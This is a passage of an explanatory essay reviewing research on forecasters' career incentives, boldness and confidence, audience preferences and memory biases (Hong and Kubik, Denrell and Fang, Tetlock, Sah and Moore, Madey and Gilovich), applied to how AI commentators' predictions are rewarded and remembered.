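*Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (Hong, Kubik and Solomon, 2000) compares stock analysts' earnings forecasts with what happened to their jobs at brokerage houses. Inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. They were also more likely to lose them over bold forecasts, meaning those far from the consensus, even after controlling for accuracy.

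Junior analysts behaved as if they knew this. Hong and colleagues found that they stayed closer to the consensus than senior analysts, published later and revised their forecasts more often. Scharfstein and Stein's herding model predicts this caution in people whose employers are still judging their ability. But boldness was not assigned at random, and junior analysts who often contradict the consensus may also displease their employers for other reasons.

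The direction of the forecast also matters. In Hong and Kubik's *Analyzing the Analysts*, accurate analysts were more likely to move to a high-status brokerage house, but among equally accurate analysts, those who were more optimistic than the consensus did better. Optimism counted for more, and accuracy for less, when the brokerage house was selling shares in the company to investors, and during the stock market mania around the turn of the century. Brokers earn money when people buy shares, so optimistic forecasts help their business and pessimistic ones hurt it.

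### Do analysts say what they believe?

Even if junior analysts are less bold than their seniors, it doesn't follow that analysts shade their forecasts, because both groups could be exaggerating.

One way to find out is to count how often forecasts go too far. The forecaster in the contest example faces a consensus of 2050 but believes the date will be 2040. An honest forecast of 2040 is equally likely to be too early or too late. With the same ten-year standard deviations, the exaggerated forecast of 2037.6 would be too early about 63% of the time, and the shaded forecast of 2045 only about 24%. Researchers don't need to know anyone's private beliefs to check whether more than half of the forecasts on one side of the consensus go too far.

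Dan Bernhardt, Murillo Campello and Edward Kutsoati ran this kind of test on stock analysts in 2006 and found exaggeration, as Marinovic and colleagues report. The economist Eric Zitzewitz had reached the same conclusion in 2001 by a different method. Chen and Jiang, in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*, also found that analysts on average give their private information too much weight. Analysts did this more when their forecasts were more favourable than the consensus, and less when they were less favourable, sometimes even giving the information too little weight. The distortion grew when analysts had more to gain from it.

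That lopsidedness is hard to explain without incentives, but plain overconfidence may account for much of the rest. In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (2020), Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues found that individual economists typically overreact to their own news. The researchers explain this by the way people form beliefs, without appealing to reputation. An economist who sincerely overreacts to a new statistic publishes the same number as one who exaggerates on purpose. The Federal Reserve Board economists Eva and Winkler argue that many of the regressions behind such findings could not have predicted forecasters' errors in later data. If they are right, some of the bias may be an accident of the sample.

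The evidence also differs between forecasts and recommendations. Marinovic and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Narasimhan Jegadeesh and Woojin Kim, which found that share prices reacted more strongly when analysts' recommendations were further from the consensus. Investors apparently thought that analysts would depart from it only with good reason.

### What is one spectacular hit worth?

Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, found that stock analysts' bold earnings forecasts were more accurate than their herding ones. Analysts were more likely to be bold if they had been accurate before, had more experience, worked for a larger broker and followed fewer industries.

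In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang reached nearly the opposite conclusion about economists, tracing frequent extreme forecasts to overreaction. NYU Stern, Fang's business school, explains in *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* that because extreme outcomes are rare, someone who weighs all the evidence will seldom predict one, while someone who trusts a hunch often will.

The following figures illustrate how large this effect can be. They use the honest-forecast formula from Ottaviani and Sørensen and do not come from Denrell and Fang's paper. An "extreme event" is an outcome at least two standard deviations above the consensus, which happens about once in 44 tries. A forecaster calls one by publishing a number at least that high. The careful forecaster and the overreactor each have a private signal as precise as the consensus. The careful forecaster averages the signal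 with the consensus, while the overreactor publishes the raw signal. The insider also weighs the evidence properly but has a signal nine times as precise as the consensus.

| | Careful | Overreactor | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of extreme events called in advance | 6% | 64% | 60% |
| Share of extreme calls that come true | 61% | 18% | 78% |
| Average squared error (repeating the consensus = 1) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

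With equally good evidence, the overreactor correctly predicts ten times as many extreme events as the careful forecaster, but is no more accurate overall than someone who just repeats the consensus. If half of forecasters are careful and half are overreactors, the overreactors make about 91% of the correct extreme calls.

The result fails if enough of the bold forecasters have real information. Suppose that 10% of forecasters are insiders and the rest divide equally between the other types. After one correct extreme call, the chance that the forecaster is an insider rises from 10% to 16%, and the chance that they are an overreactor rises from 45% to 76%. After a second correct extreme call, the chance of an insider is still 16%. Denrell (2013) made the same point in a *Harvard Business Review* interview, *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, saying that even two successful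 bold predictions are more likely a fluke. Counting false alarms would distinguish the two types much faster, because the overreactor makes more than four wrong extreme calls for every right one, while the insider makes about one wrong call for every three or four right ones.

Denrell and Fang ran two laboratory experiments and then studied *The Wall Street Journal*'s survey of about 50 economists from July 2002 to July 2005. In the laboratory, according to Denrell, people who made wild but successful bets were on average the worst predictors, and wild predictions seemed to come from personality, including a tolerance for risk and for nonconformity. For the survey, FT Alphaville reports, a prediction or an outcome counted as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average prediction. The economist with the most correct extreme calls (six) had the worst record in the survey, with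 forecasts that missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for everyone else.

Denrell's best example is Sung Won Sohn, who came closest in the last round of the data by predicting high inflation when the consensus was that it would stay low. Sohn credited a visit to a California jeans maker that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the previous two rounds, Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

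### How far to trust the three years

A post on the finance blog Daily Speculations argued that three years of field data was very little and that the authors had not adequately explained why they chose those three. With two surveys a year, the period contains seven rounds, all from one stretch of one country's economic history. The post also objected to the measure of success at extreme calls, which had a correlation of 0.53 with average error. Someone who publishes many extreme numbers will automatically make more correct extreme calls and larger errors, so some correlation is built in.

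The second objection partly restates Denrell and Fang's argument, but it is a stronger objection to the claim that the hits reveal poor *judgment*. Denrell chose this survey because its forecasters, unlike television pundits, supposedly had no incentive to make optimistic predictions. But the *Journal*'s article about each round's winner is just the sort of prize that forecasters compete for in the contest model. An economist trying to win it would produce the same hits and errors as one with bad judgment.

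Another reason for caution is that US short-term interest rates were around 1% for much of this period, so a forecast of 1.2% could count as extreme even though few people would call it bold.

The general pattern has some support elsewhere. *Forecaster Overconfidence and Market Survey Performance*, a study of a German survey on the DAX share index, found that people whose forecasts varied more had larger errors. Almost no forecaster had an information advantage in these markets. None of the 33 economists with the longest records in Mitchell and Pearce's sample predicted bond yields or the yen better than an assumption of no change. That probably explains much of the conflict with Clement and Tse, since analysts who follow a handful of companies can learn things that other analysts don't know. Clement and Tse also used a milder definition of "bold". They counted a forecast as bold if it was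 above both the analyst's previous forecast and the consensus, or below both, so even a small revision could qualify.

### AI commentators and the employers they don't have

In finance, boldness hurt junior employees whose bosses tracked their accuracy. It seems to have helped independent forecasters, established figures, and anyone whose boldness suited their employer's business. Few AI commentators are junior employees whose forecasts are tracked this way. A young researcher at a university or government institute may well keep quiet about an unusual AI timeline forecast for the same reasons as a junior analyst, but no employer compares that forecast with the outcome every quarter, as a brokerage house would.

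Newsletter writers and podcasters are more like economists whose firms carry their own names. They depend on publicity, and the *Blue Chip* data suggest that their forecasts should be the furthest from the consensus in both directions, whether they predict superintelligence or a crash. AI company executives are more like analysts covering a share that their own firm is selling. They are likely to be rewarded only for optimism, and the evidence from brokerage houses suggests that the rewards are greatest during a boom.

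Boldness may not reduce accuracy in AI forecasting as it did in economics. Bold economists did badly because the consensus was very hard to beat and most of them were reading the same statistics. Todd's scoring of the last 18 months showed that the consensus on AI has recently been much easier to beat. Some AI commentators also have private evidence from the laboratories, so there are probably more insiders among bold AI forecasters than among economists predicting inflation, though a listener who hears only the successful predictions can't tell who the insiders are.

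In finance, unlike in most of AI, listeners can also check how a forecaster has done before, but few seem to do so. A column in Big Think complained that a different forecaster won the *Journal*'s ranking almost every year, and that the newspaper wrote up the 2012 winners without mentioning their earlier results. The newspaper had Sohn's two bad rounds on record. Someone who predicts human-level AI in 2030 has no earlier rounds to look up, unless somebody has kept a list of their other predictions.

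## Do audiences and the media prefer confident forecasters to accurate ones?

Readers may ignore a forecaster's record because checking it is too much trouble, or because they like confident forecasters so much that a bad record would not put them off. To tell which, someone has to score a large group of forecasters and see who gets the attention.

### Foxes, hedgehogs and fame

Tetlock spent about two decades studying expert predictions for the book *Expert Political Judgment*. The study covered 284 experts and 82,361 predictions, according to *Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air*, by Donaldson, Doubleday and colleagues. A typical question asked whether there would be more of something, such as economic growth, less of it, or roughly no change. The expert gave each outcome a probability, and the three had to add up to 100%.

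On a question with three possible outcomes, someone who knows nothing can give each a one-third chance and earn a Brier score of 0.22, averaged over the outcomes (lower is better). Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that when experts were 90% confident, they were right about 70% of the time. An expert who always gives one outcome 90% and the others 5% each, and is right 70% of the time, scores 0.175. Giving the outcomes 70%, 15% and 15% instead would have scored 0.155. So this expert knows a good deal and loses only a little by being overconfident. The boom forecasters, who gave 65% to things that happened 15% of the time, would score about 0.33 on such questions, much worse than someone who knows nothing.

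Thinking style distinguished the better forecasters from the worse ones, while age, education and fame made little difference. Tetlock borrowed two labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs know one big thing, such as libertarianism, Marxism or environmentalism, and apply it everywhere. Foxes take ideas from many places, accept not knowing who is right, and often use "but" and "although". Donaldson and colleagues, summarizing the book, report that foxes were more accurate in virtually every field and period. A hedgehog can hold any opinion, so the label fits both someone who derives every AI forecast from the growth of computing power and someone who derives every forecast from the belief that AI is a bubble.

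The media favoured experts with a less balanced style of thinking, but this result is more limited than its reputation suggests. In *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock reports that "balanced" thinkers, who tended to argue "on the one hand" and "on the other", were less overconfident (r = .37) and less in the limelight (r = .28). The r is a correlation, which is 0 if two things are unrelated and 1 if they move together perfectly. If we split the experts into a more balanced half and a less balanced half, and assume bell-shaped distributions, a correlation of .28 means that about 59% of the less balanced half would be among the more famous half of experts, compared with 41% of the more balanced half.

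Neither correlation measures whether more famous experts make worse forecasts, as the popular version of this finding claims, because both concern balance. If balance were the only thing connecting fame to overconfidence, the correlation between those two would be about .10 (.37 × .28), which is tiny. It could be much larger if fame and overconfidence are connected in other ways, but we can't tell from these two correlations. And an overconfident expert can still be fairly accurate, as the example of the 90% forecaster shows. Tetlock has encouraged the popular version, writing in the newspaper article on boom and doom forecasters that "the qualities that make foxes more accurate also make them less popular". Donaldson and colleagues took a milder claim from the book, that popularity made experts more confident but not more accurate.

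Tetlock thought that overconfidence and fame probably each contributed to the other. Journalists may call overconfident experts because they are more quotable, but those experts may also be more likely to seek out journalists. Fame might also make people more confident. If attention-seeking explains most of the correlation, television producers who started inviting foxes would find many of them unwilling to appear.

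In the Wharton interview, Tetlock put more of the blame on the media. He imagined a producer choosing between two guests to discuss Saudi Arabia. One confidently predicts a fundamentalist coup within a couple of years. The other describes some sources of instability and some powerful forces against change, and concludes that the most likely outcome is more of the same. Tetlock thinks the producer would obviously invite the first guest. He is probably right, but this is a thought experiment and not a finding.

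### Good forecasters nobody had heard of

Later tournaments looked for accurate forecasters without starting from well-known ones. Tetlock's group entered the US intelligence agencies' tournaments, which began in 2011, as the Good Judgment Project, and its forecasters included ordinary members of the public. According to The Artful Parent, Barbara Mellers and colleagues analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants in a 2015 paper. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that the project found ways to spot and cultivate forecasting talent that the earlier research had not.

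This project identified the superforecasters, who could not have been found through television. The tournaments show that fame is an unnecessary filter for finding good forecasters, and probably a poor one. They are not evidence that famous pundits forecast worse, because the pundits didn't have to answer the same questions. Superforecasters who were accurate about world politics were not accurate about AI, though.

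Forecasting skill doesn't always show up so clearly. UCLA Anderson Review's *Experts Struggle to Accurately Forecast Societal Change* describes two tournaments in which teams of social scientists forecast trends such as political polarisation and life satisfaction during the COVID-19 pandemic. The teams that did best in the first tournament did not typically do best in the second. In the first, 86 teams made 359 forecasts, and with only about four forecasts per team, it is hard to identify the skilled ones.

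### Pundits on Sunday television

Tetlock promised the experts anonymity and chose the questions. Donaldson and colleagues, writing for a public policy course at Hamilton College, instead scored named American pundits on predictions they had volunteered in public. They started with 22 of the most widely read newspaper columnists and 36 people who had appeared at least five times on the main Sunday talk shows. Two people were on both lists, which left 56 names, and they drew 26 of these at random.

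For each person, they searched columns or television transcripts from September 2007 to December 2008, which included the 2008 presidential election. They rated the language of every testable prediction from 1 (it will not happen) to 5 (it will), with 3 for a hedge. A prediction gained a point if it leaned toward the correct outcome and lost one if it leaned toward the wrong outcome, and a hedge scored zero. The final score was the average multiplied by ten, so it ran from −10 to 10.

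The economist Paul Krugman had the highest score, 8.2, after getting 15 of 17 predictions right, most of them about the economy. The columnist Cal Thomas had the lowest, −8.7, after getting 14 of 15 wrong. Six of the 26 did significantly better than a coin flip and four did significantly worse. The other 16 did not differ significantly from a coin flip, in many cases because they made so few predictions. Someone who makes ten predictions has to get nine right to do significantly better than chance on the usual statistical test.

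A coin toss is also an odd benchmark for pundits, because some of their predictions were far from 50-50 questions. One of Maureen Dowd's correct predictions, for example, was that the United States would keep a huge number of troops in Iraq for a long time. Some pundits also made essentially the same prediction repeatedly. Senator Lindsey Graham, a friend and adviser of the Republican candidate John McCain, predicted McCain's victory in various ways and got 27 of 41 predictions wrong. If McCain had won, Graham might have looked very accurate. Liberals did better than conservatives in a year when the Democrats won, and still did better when Donaldson and colleagues removed predictions about the November election. The researchers doubted, with good reason, that this would hold in other years.

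A more serious problem for the question of confidence is that their test counted hedges as failures, because it compared correct predictions with all predictions. The television journalist Sam Donaldson, one of the four who did significantly worse than a coin, had 7 predictions right, 9 wrong and 9 hedged. Without the hedges, he was right 7 times out of 16, and a coin would do that badly or worse 40% of the time.

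The pundits said "will" and "won't" far more often than "probably". Politicians and journalists with long careers used especially strong language. But none of the study's regressions tested whether pundits who used stronger language were right less often. Donaldson and colleagues found worse records among conservatives and people with law degrees, and suggested that these groups think like hedgehogs, but this is a guess because they didn't measure how the 26 people thought. Everyone in the sample was already famous, so the study doesn't show whether obscure commentators would have done better. Still, the results make it hard to believe that the Sunday shows choose their guests for accuracy.

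### Confidence is not boldness

The language scale measured confidence, or how certain people sound. Boldness is different because it depends on how far a forecast is from the consensus. Someone who is 99% sure that next year's best AI model will beat this year's is very confident but not bold. Someone who gives a 20% chance to a collapse in AI investment next year, when informed people say 2%, is making a bold forecast without claiming much certainty. Graham, who predicted a McCain victory two days before the vote despite clear polling to the contrary, was both bold and confident.

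A guest who is certain there will be a Saudi coup also has an unusual opinion and a dramatic story about soaring oil prices. If that guest gets on television, we don't know whether the producer liked the certainty, the opinion or the story. Most research on audiences varies only the forecaster's certainty.

Smith and Wooten (2013), in *Pundits*, found that confidence was associated with a larger gain in Twitter followers than accuracy was. They collected over a billion tweets around the 2012 baseball playoffs and used a program to pick out 1.6 million predictions. They classed a prediction as confident if it used a strong verb, as in "the Bears will destroy the Dogs" rather than "the Bears will beat the Dogs". Then they compared follower counts, controlling for factors such as account age and how often the account tweeted. Among professional pundits, being confident every time was associated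 with almost 17% more followers, while predicting every playoff game correctly was associated with only 3.5% more. For amateurs, the figures were almost 20% and 7%.

Smith and Wooten concluded that the public demands confidence, because amateurs have no television network telling them how to talk. But "destroy" is a claim about the margin of victory as well as a sign of certainty, so their measure partly captures boldness. Popular accounts may also have started talking that way after they became popular. And we would expect accuracy to have a small effect even if the public loved it, because baseball involves a lot of luck and people who had followed an account for years could not have known how it would do in one October. The result shows that loud accounts were popular, but it is weak evidence of what their followers would do with a proper track record.

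### What happens when people buy advice

Experimenters can vary how confident an adviser sounds separately from how often the adviser is right. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) showed college students two fictional financial advisers who gave the chances that various stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. Students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments, and the later experiments showed that an adviser's confidence affected how knowledgeable students thought the adviser was. Psychologists call this use of confidence as a sign of knowledge the confidence heuristic.

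Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, had people sell advice to each other. Advisers were overconfident, which helped them sell. They were more overconfident still when they competed for customers than when each was paired with one customer. This held even when some advisers were better than others.

A *New Scientist* report on Moore's work, quoted in Neuroscience Marketing's *Convince with Confidence*, describes an experiment in which volunteers earned cash for guessing people's weights from photographs. In each of eight rounds, they bought advice from one of four advisers, seeing how confident each adviser was but not the guess itself. The more confident advisers sold more from the start, so advisers gave increasingly precise answers as the game went on. This trend disappeared when buyers had only one adviser and chose whether to buy. In later rounds, buyers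 tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence was stronger.

In Ottaviani and Sørensen's contest, forecasters move away from the consensus because their rivals cluster there. Moore's advisers instead claimed increasing certainty about whatever they believed. Both kinds of competition reward people for overstating what they know. AI commentators could move away from the consensus, claim more certainty, or do both.

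The buyers' behaviour makes more sense if confident people usually know more. *Trust is a two way street*, a 2025 paper on advice, describes the relation between confidence and accuracy as weak to nonexistent. In the social scientists' pandemic tournaments, forecasters who had published on a topic tended to predict it more accurately, but those who felt more confident did not.

### What happens when errors become visible

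The experiments on buying advice seem to conflict with the work of Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues, who in 2007 and 2008 asked people to judge hypothetical eyewitnesses. Confident witnesses lost a lot of credibility when they turned out to be wrong about something, while unsure witnesses lost much less. People seemed to value calibration, that is, being confident when right and unsure when wrong.

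Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, suspected that the difference lay in how easily people could see the errors. Their participants, like those in Moore's market, guessed people's weights from photographs. Each participant made an estimate, received advice from a fictional adviser, and could then revise the estimate. Better answers earned more tickets in a lottery with $100 prizes. The advisers' average confidence was either about 95% or about 30%, and they were either right on all of the first five photographs or wrong on all five.

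In the first experiment, 184 people were told the right answer after each of these photographs. The second had 377 people in three groups. One got this feedback free, one never got it, and one could buy it. The table gives the average credibility ratings (out of 5) in the second experiment.

| | Confident adviser | Unsure adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free feedback, adviser always right | 4.41 | 4.27 |
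| Free feedback, adviser always wrong | 2.39 | 2.98 |
| No feedback | 3.54 | 3.20 |

When participants could see the advisers' errors for free, they gave the worst rating to the confident adviser who was always wrong. They rated the confident adviser who was always right barely higher than the unsure one. False confidence therefore risked a poor rating for little gain.

When participants had no feedback on advisers' accuracy, they rated confident advisers higher than unsure ones and moved their estimates 93% of the way toward a confident adviser's answer, compared with 60% for an unsure one. Both differences were about half a standard deviation, which psychologists would call a medium-sized effect. Participants rated a confident adviser whose accuracy they could not check well below one they had seen get everything right (3.54 against 4.41), but they followed the advice of both equally closely.

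The participants who could buy feedback are the most useful group for thinking about pundits. Checking was expensive, since checking the adviser on one photograph cost one lottery ticket and an excellent answer earned at most two. Only 44% of participants ever did it. Among customers of confident advisers, 35% checked at least once, compared with 53% among customers of unsure advisers. Those who never checked moved 83% of the way toward a confident adviser's answer and 42% of the way toward an unsure adviser's. Those who did check moved about equally far toward both (67% and 68%), but they may have been more sceptical to begin with, since they had chosen to check.

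This suggests that bold forecasters can escape their misses even if nobody forgets them. If a confident manner stops people from checking, they never learn about the miss. In the inequality *pG* > (1 − *p*)*rL*, the share of misses that people remember (*r*) can't be larger than the share they notice. Noticing takes work in AI. To judge what Zitron said about Meta, Luu went through the company's accounts, and a reader who already found Zitron convincing had little reason to do the same. People judging long-range timeline forecasts are like the group that got no feedback, because nobody can see in 2026 whether a forecast for 2040 is wrong.

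Confident forecasters probably also have an advantage in public life that they lacked in the experiment. The participants had money at stake and wanted the right answer, whereas a podcast listener usually loses nothing by believing a wrong date for human-level AI and may be listening for fun. But Sah and colleagues gave each participant only one adviser, while a public forecaster has rivals who will check the predictions for free and publish the results.

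Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied ...*, review research suggesting that advisers knowingly give overconfident advice because they expect to benefit from it. One of the studies they cite, Alex Van Zant's *Strategically overconfident (to a fault)*, traces advisers' confidence to self-promotion. If that is right, some advisers use overconfidence to sell their advice. They can do this without exaggerating the answer itself, by overstating their certainty about a conventional one.

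### Does honest uncertainty cost a forecaster anything?

Gaertig and Simmons doubt that forecasters should sound as sure as possible, because sounding unsure of yourself is different from saying that the future is uncertain. In their earlier work, which Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* describes, people rated predictions about sport. They preferred advisers who seemed confident, but they rated uncertain advice, such as "there is a 57 percent chance that the Chicago Cubs will win", as highly as certain advice or higher.

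Gaertig and Simmons then ran 12 experiments, with 17,615 people, to see whether people would act on such advice as well as rate it highly. In most of them, participants predicted the results of upcoming games for a small bonus, then saw someone else's prediction and could use it instead of their own. Half saw only a best guess, for example that two football teams would score 45 points in total. The other half saw the same best guess along with a 75% chance that the total would be between 30 and 60. In 11 of the 12 experiments, people were more likely to use the advice when it came with a range, though the difference was not always statistically significant. The pattern did not depend on how wide the range was, how good the advice was, or whether people knew the adviser's past performance.

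Gaertig and Simmons suggest that a claim to know the exact score isn't very credible to anyone who knows that games are unpredictable. A range also shows people when their own guess is unreasonable. Someone who had guessed 70 points learns that this is outside the likely range, and may take the advice instead.

These results may not apply directly to public forecasters. In ten of the 12 experiments the advice came from a statistical model, and people may expect a computer to give ranges while wanting a human expert to commit. The participants were also choosing how to answer a question already in front of them, whereas a pundit first has to get noticed. A forecaster who says "most likely 2036, and probably between 2030 and 2048" may well persuade more of the people who read the forecast than one who says "2036". But if either forecast gets a headline, it will probably give only the year 2036.

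Audiences also differ in whether they take confidence as a sign of expertise. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) gave people the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. People who did badly on it took high confidence as a sign of expertise. People who did well tended to take it as a sign of incompetence and saw moderately confident forecasters as the experts, unless certainty seemed justified. The reversal held whether people judged a single forecaster or chose between forecasters, on subjects including financial advice and sport.

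That could explain some of the disagreement among the earlier studies, which averaged over everybody. It also means that two AI commentators can benefit from opposite styles. One might gain a large audience by sounding certain, while another gains a smaller one, perhaps with more influence over policy or investment, by giving careful probabilities. Nobody seems to have measured how reflective the audiences of AI commentators are.

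Palmeira and Heath also found that forecasters look more expert when their confidence varies from one prediction to the next. Advisers can even gain by lowering their average confidence, as long as it varies more. Someone who is 95% sure of one prediction and 55% sure of another appears to know which is more reliable. Well-calibrated forecasters will sound like this because some questions are easier than others, but a skilled faker can sound the same. A listener who hears only one interview can't see how a forecaster's confidence varies between predictions.

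## Are hits remembered and misses forgotten?

People who never check a forecast can't hold a miss against the forecaster. But even people who see the outcome may forget it. The most direct evidence on whether they forget misses faster than hits comes from experiments on prophetic dreams.

*Effect of Temporal Focus on the Recall of Expectancy-Consistent and Expectancy-Inconsistent Information* (Madey and Gilovich, 1993) reports four experiments on why people hold on to beliefs that events often contradict, such as the belief that it always rains after you wash the car. *Psychological factors in precognitive dream experiences* (Watt, Ashley and colleagues, 2014) describes the method. Participants read a diary, supposedly by a student, recording dreams and each day's events. In one entry the student had "an ominous dream of terrible failure". The dream came true if the student then asked someone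 out and was flatly refused, and did not if the person said yes. Madey and Gilovich had checked beforehand that the two kinds of event were equally vivid. Participants later recalled two or three times as many dreams that came true, along with their events, as dreams that did not.

Watt and colleagues repeated the experiment with 85 people, using almost the same diary. It contained eight dreams, four followed by a matching event and four by a contradictory one. Participants knew they would have to remember the diary and were told to pay equal attention to all of it. After playing an unrelated word game for five minutes, they recalled an average of 2.09 of the four hits (52%) and 0.86 of the four misses (22%).

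The inequality *pG* > (1 − *p*)*rL* assumes that people remember every hit. If they forget some hits too, *r* should be the share of misses they remember divided by the share of hits they remember, which is about 0.41 here. A bold call with a 10% chance of coming true would then be worth making if the gain from a hit were more than 3.7 times the loss from a miss, compared with nine times if people remembered hits and misses equally well. A forecaster who is right 10% of the time would still be right in only about 21% of the forecasts people remember.

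Participants' belief in the paranormal made no detectable difference to their recall. The third who believed least recalled an average of 2.11 hits and 0.71 misses, much like everyone else. So wishful thinking probably doesn't explain the result, and AI sceptics may well also remember an enthusiast's hits better than the misses.

The experiment may understate how easily people forget misses. In the diary, a miss was itself a striking event, since the student got the date. When somebody wrongly predicts a crash in AI shares, usually nothing happens that people would remember. But the diary's readers heard about each outcome only once, while a public forecaster's rivals may bring up a miss for years.

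### "Soon" and "by 2027"

Madey and Gilovich found that people remembered confirming events better than contradictory ones only when their expectation was temporally unfocused, meaning they did not know when the relevant event was likely to occur. When they did know, which made the expectation focused, they remembered both kinds of event about equally well. The fourth experiment linked this difference to attention. People with unfocused expectations spent longer on confirming events, while those with focused expectations divided their time more evenly.

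Madey and Gilovich explained this by distinguishing between one-sided and two-sided events. A football match is two-sided, because a fan who expects a win will notice a defeat just as much. The belief that the phone always rings when you are in the shower involves a one-sided event, because you notice when the phone rings during a shower but not when it doesn't.

"AI will soon cause mass unemployment" is one-sided in this sense, because there is no particular day when people would notice that it hasn't happened. "AI will cause mass unemployment by the end of 2027" is two-sided, at least on 1 January 2028, when people could check it. So we should expect people to notice undated forecasts mainly when they come true, and dated ones whether or not they come true. A forecaster who wants to be remembered only for hits should leave out the date, though that means giving up the chance to win the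 prize in Ottaviani and Sørensen's contest.

It is unclear how far this applies to AI predictions. Madey and Gilovich's participants did not have to remember a date for years. Someone who reads in 2026 that human-level AI will arrive by 2045 has nothing to watch for in the meantime, and will probably have forgotten the date by then. A date probably helps most if it is close or if somebody writes it down.

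Few dreams seemed prophetic when people wrote them down in advance. Watt and colleagues recount how Theodore Besterman, in a study published in 1933, asked people to record their dreams on waking and post him a copy. Of 265 dreams in the first series, only two seemed even "moderately" prophetic. Two later registries of premonitions, one in London and one in the United States, faltered, apparently in part because too few predictions matched any specific incident.

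Vague forecasts have a further advantage, because people are good at finding events to fit them. In a second study, Watt and colleagues gave 50 students dream reports paired at random with news articles and asked for connections. The average student found 11 connections in four pairs. Students who believed more strongly in prophetic dreams found more (a correlation of .34), though belief had made no difference to memory in the first study. Belief may likewise lead Zitron's admirers to think the "dying company" prediction came true, even if they remember it accurately.

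### Remembering your own predictions

The diary's readers were remembering someone else's predictions, as a pundit's audience does. In *The reciprocal relationship between episodic memory and future thinking*, Patel, McCurdy and colleagues (2022) studied people's memory for the outcomes of their own predictions. Their 23 students learned about 16 strangers, each with one strong trait, such as being very outgoing. The students then made 32 predictions about which of two things a stranger would do, and after each one they immediately learned what the stranger "really" did. The strangers acted in character half the time.

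Afterwards, the students saw each pair of behaviours again and had to pick the one that had happened. They were right 89% of the time when the stranger had acted in character and 69% when the stranger had not. The outcomes depended on the stranger's trait, not on the student's prediction, but students predicted the in-character behaviour 83% of the time. The gap remained when Patel and colleagues counted only the trials with that prediction, where in-character behaviour was a hit and out-of-character behaviour was a miss.

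Guessing could produce the whole gap, however. Suppose the students remembered 58% of both kinds of outcome and, when they had forgotten, picked the in-character behaviour 74% of the time. They would score 89% and 69%, which were their actual scores. The rest of the experiment fits this explanation. When students had to write down what each stranger had done, which makes guessing much harder, they recalled 28% of the details of in-character behaviour and 26% of the details of out-of-character behaviour, a difference that could easily be chance. Guessing is a smaller problem in the dream experiments because their participants also had to write down what happened.

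Research on how people remember their own predictions may also not apply to pundits' predictions. When a pundit's bold call fails, the many listeners who never believed it turn out to be right. If people best remember what fits their own expectations, these listeners should remember bold misses better than bold hits, the opposite of the usual complaint.

Psychologists disagree about whether people remember information better when it fits their expectations or when it contradicts them. *The Role of Memory Biases in Stereotype Maintenance*, a meta-analysis of 26 experiments on existing social groups, found better memory for information that confirmed expectations. Patel and colleagues cite two other meta-analyses of memory for people and groups that found the opposite. In their own data, students remembered out-of-character behaviour better when they had said at the time that it was unexpected.

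### Once it happens, it was obvious

After an event, people tend to believe that it was more predictable than it seemed beforehand. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in experiments published in 1975. Telling people how a historical episode had ended made that ending seem more likely to them, whether or not the reported ending was true. They were mostly unaware of the effect and overestimated how much people who had not been told the ending had known.

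Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, divide the bias into three levels. The first is memory distortion ("I said it would happen"). For instance, a voter who gave Barack Obama a 60% chance in August 2008 might remember it after the election as 80%. The second is inevitability ("it had to happen"), a belief about the world. The third is foreseeability ("I knew it would happen"), a belief about one's own abilities. Experiments can partly separate the three, although Roese and Vohs say the evidence for this is still sparse.

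Fischhoff and Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's diplomatic trips in 1972, and later to recall their estimates. People misremembered their estimates as closer to what had happened (Bernstein et al., 2016, *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias*). Voters do the same after national elections, according to Petrova (2026) in *Voters rewrite past election predictions to protect their political identities*.

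All this is bad for someone who has just made a bold hit. Suppose half of forecasters are experts who would have called a given event 90% of the time, and the other half are guessers who call events only as often as the public's odds suggest. If the public gave the event a 10% chance, a correct call raises the probability that the forecaster is an expert from 50% to 90%. If people now think they had given it 30%, the same call raises it to only 75%. (The numbers are invented, but the direction is general.)

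A bold miss can also look worse in hindsight. If the predicted crash does not come, people may decide that anyone could have seen it never would. Hindsight bias then lowers *G*, the gain from a hit, and raises *L*, the loss from a miss.

Roese and Vohs report that a good causal story strengthens hindsight bias, and that surprising outcomes increase it only if people find an explanation that resolves the surprise. Forecasters who explain on television why their prediction was bound to come true therefore weaken the evidence that it was hard to make. The best protection is proof that informed people disagreed at the time. Marcus's "pure fantasy" remark helps Schmidt because it makes it difficult to claim that everybody expected AI to solve famous mathematical problems.

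Hindsight bias can also help bold forecasters, because it leads people to blame those who failed to see something coming. Roese and Vohs give the example of a doctor whose patient sues over a tumour that became unmistakable only on a later X-ray. Similarly, after a surprising advance in AI, forecasters who had reasonable doubts may look incompetent, while the person who predicted it escapes blame, even if they get less credit than they deserve. Roese and Vohs also cite the psychologist Robyn Dawes's argument that people looking back neglect randomness and overestimate how well anyone could have predicted events. People who make this mistake will keep looking for someone who can predict the future. It is an open question whether avoiding blame helps public forecasters more than losing credit hurts them, since these experiments mostly concern people's judgments about their own forecasts or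 about someone's past decisions.

### Misses that never close

People can remember a miss and still dismiss it. *Do Attitudes Affect Memory*, a meta-analysis with experiments, found only inconsistent evidence that people forget information that conflicts with their attitudes. They often study it carefully to argue against it, and remember it fairly well. A forecaster's admirers may likewise know about a miss and have a rebuttal ready.

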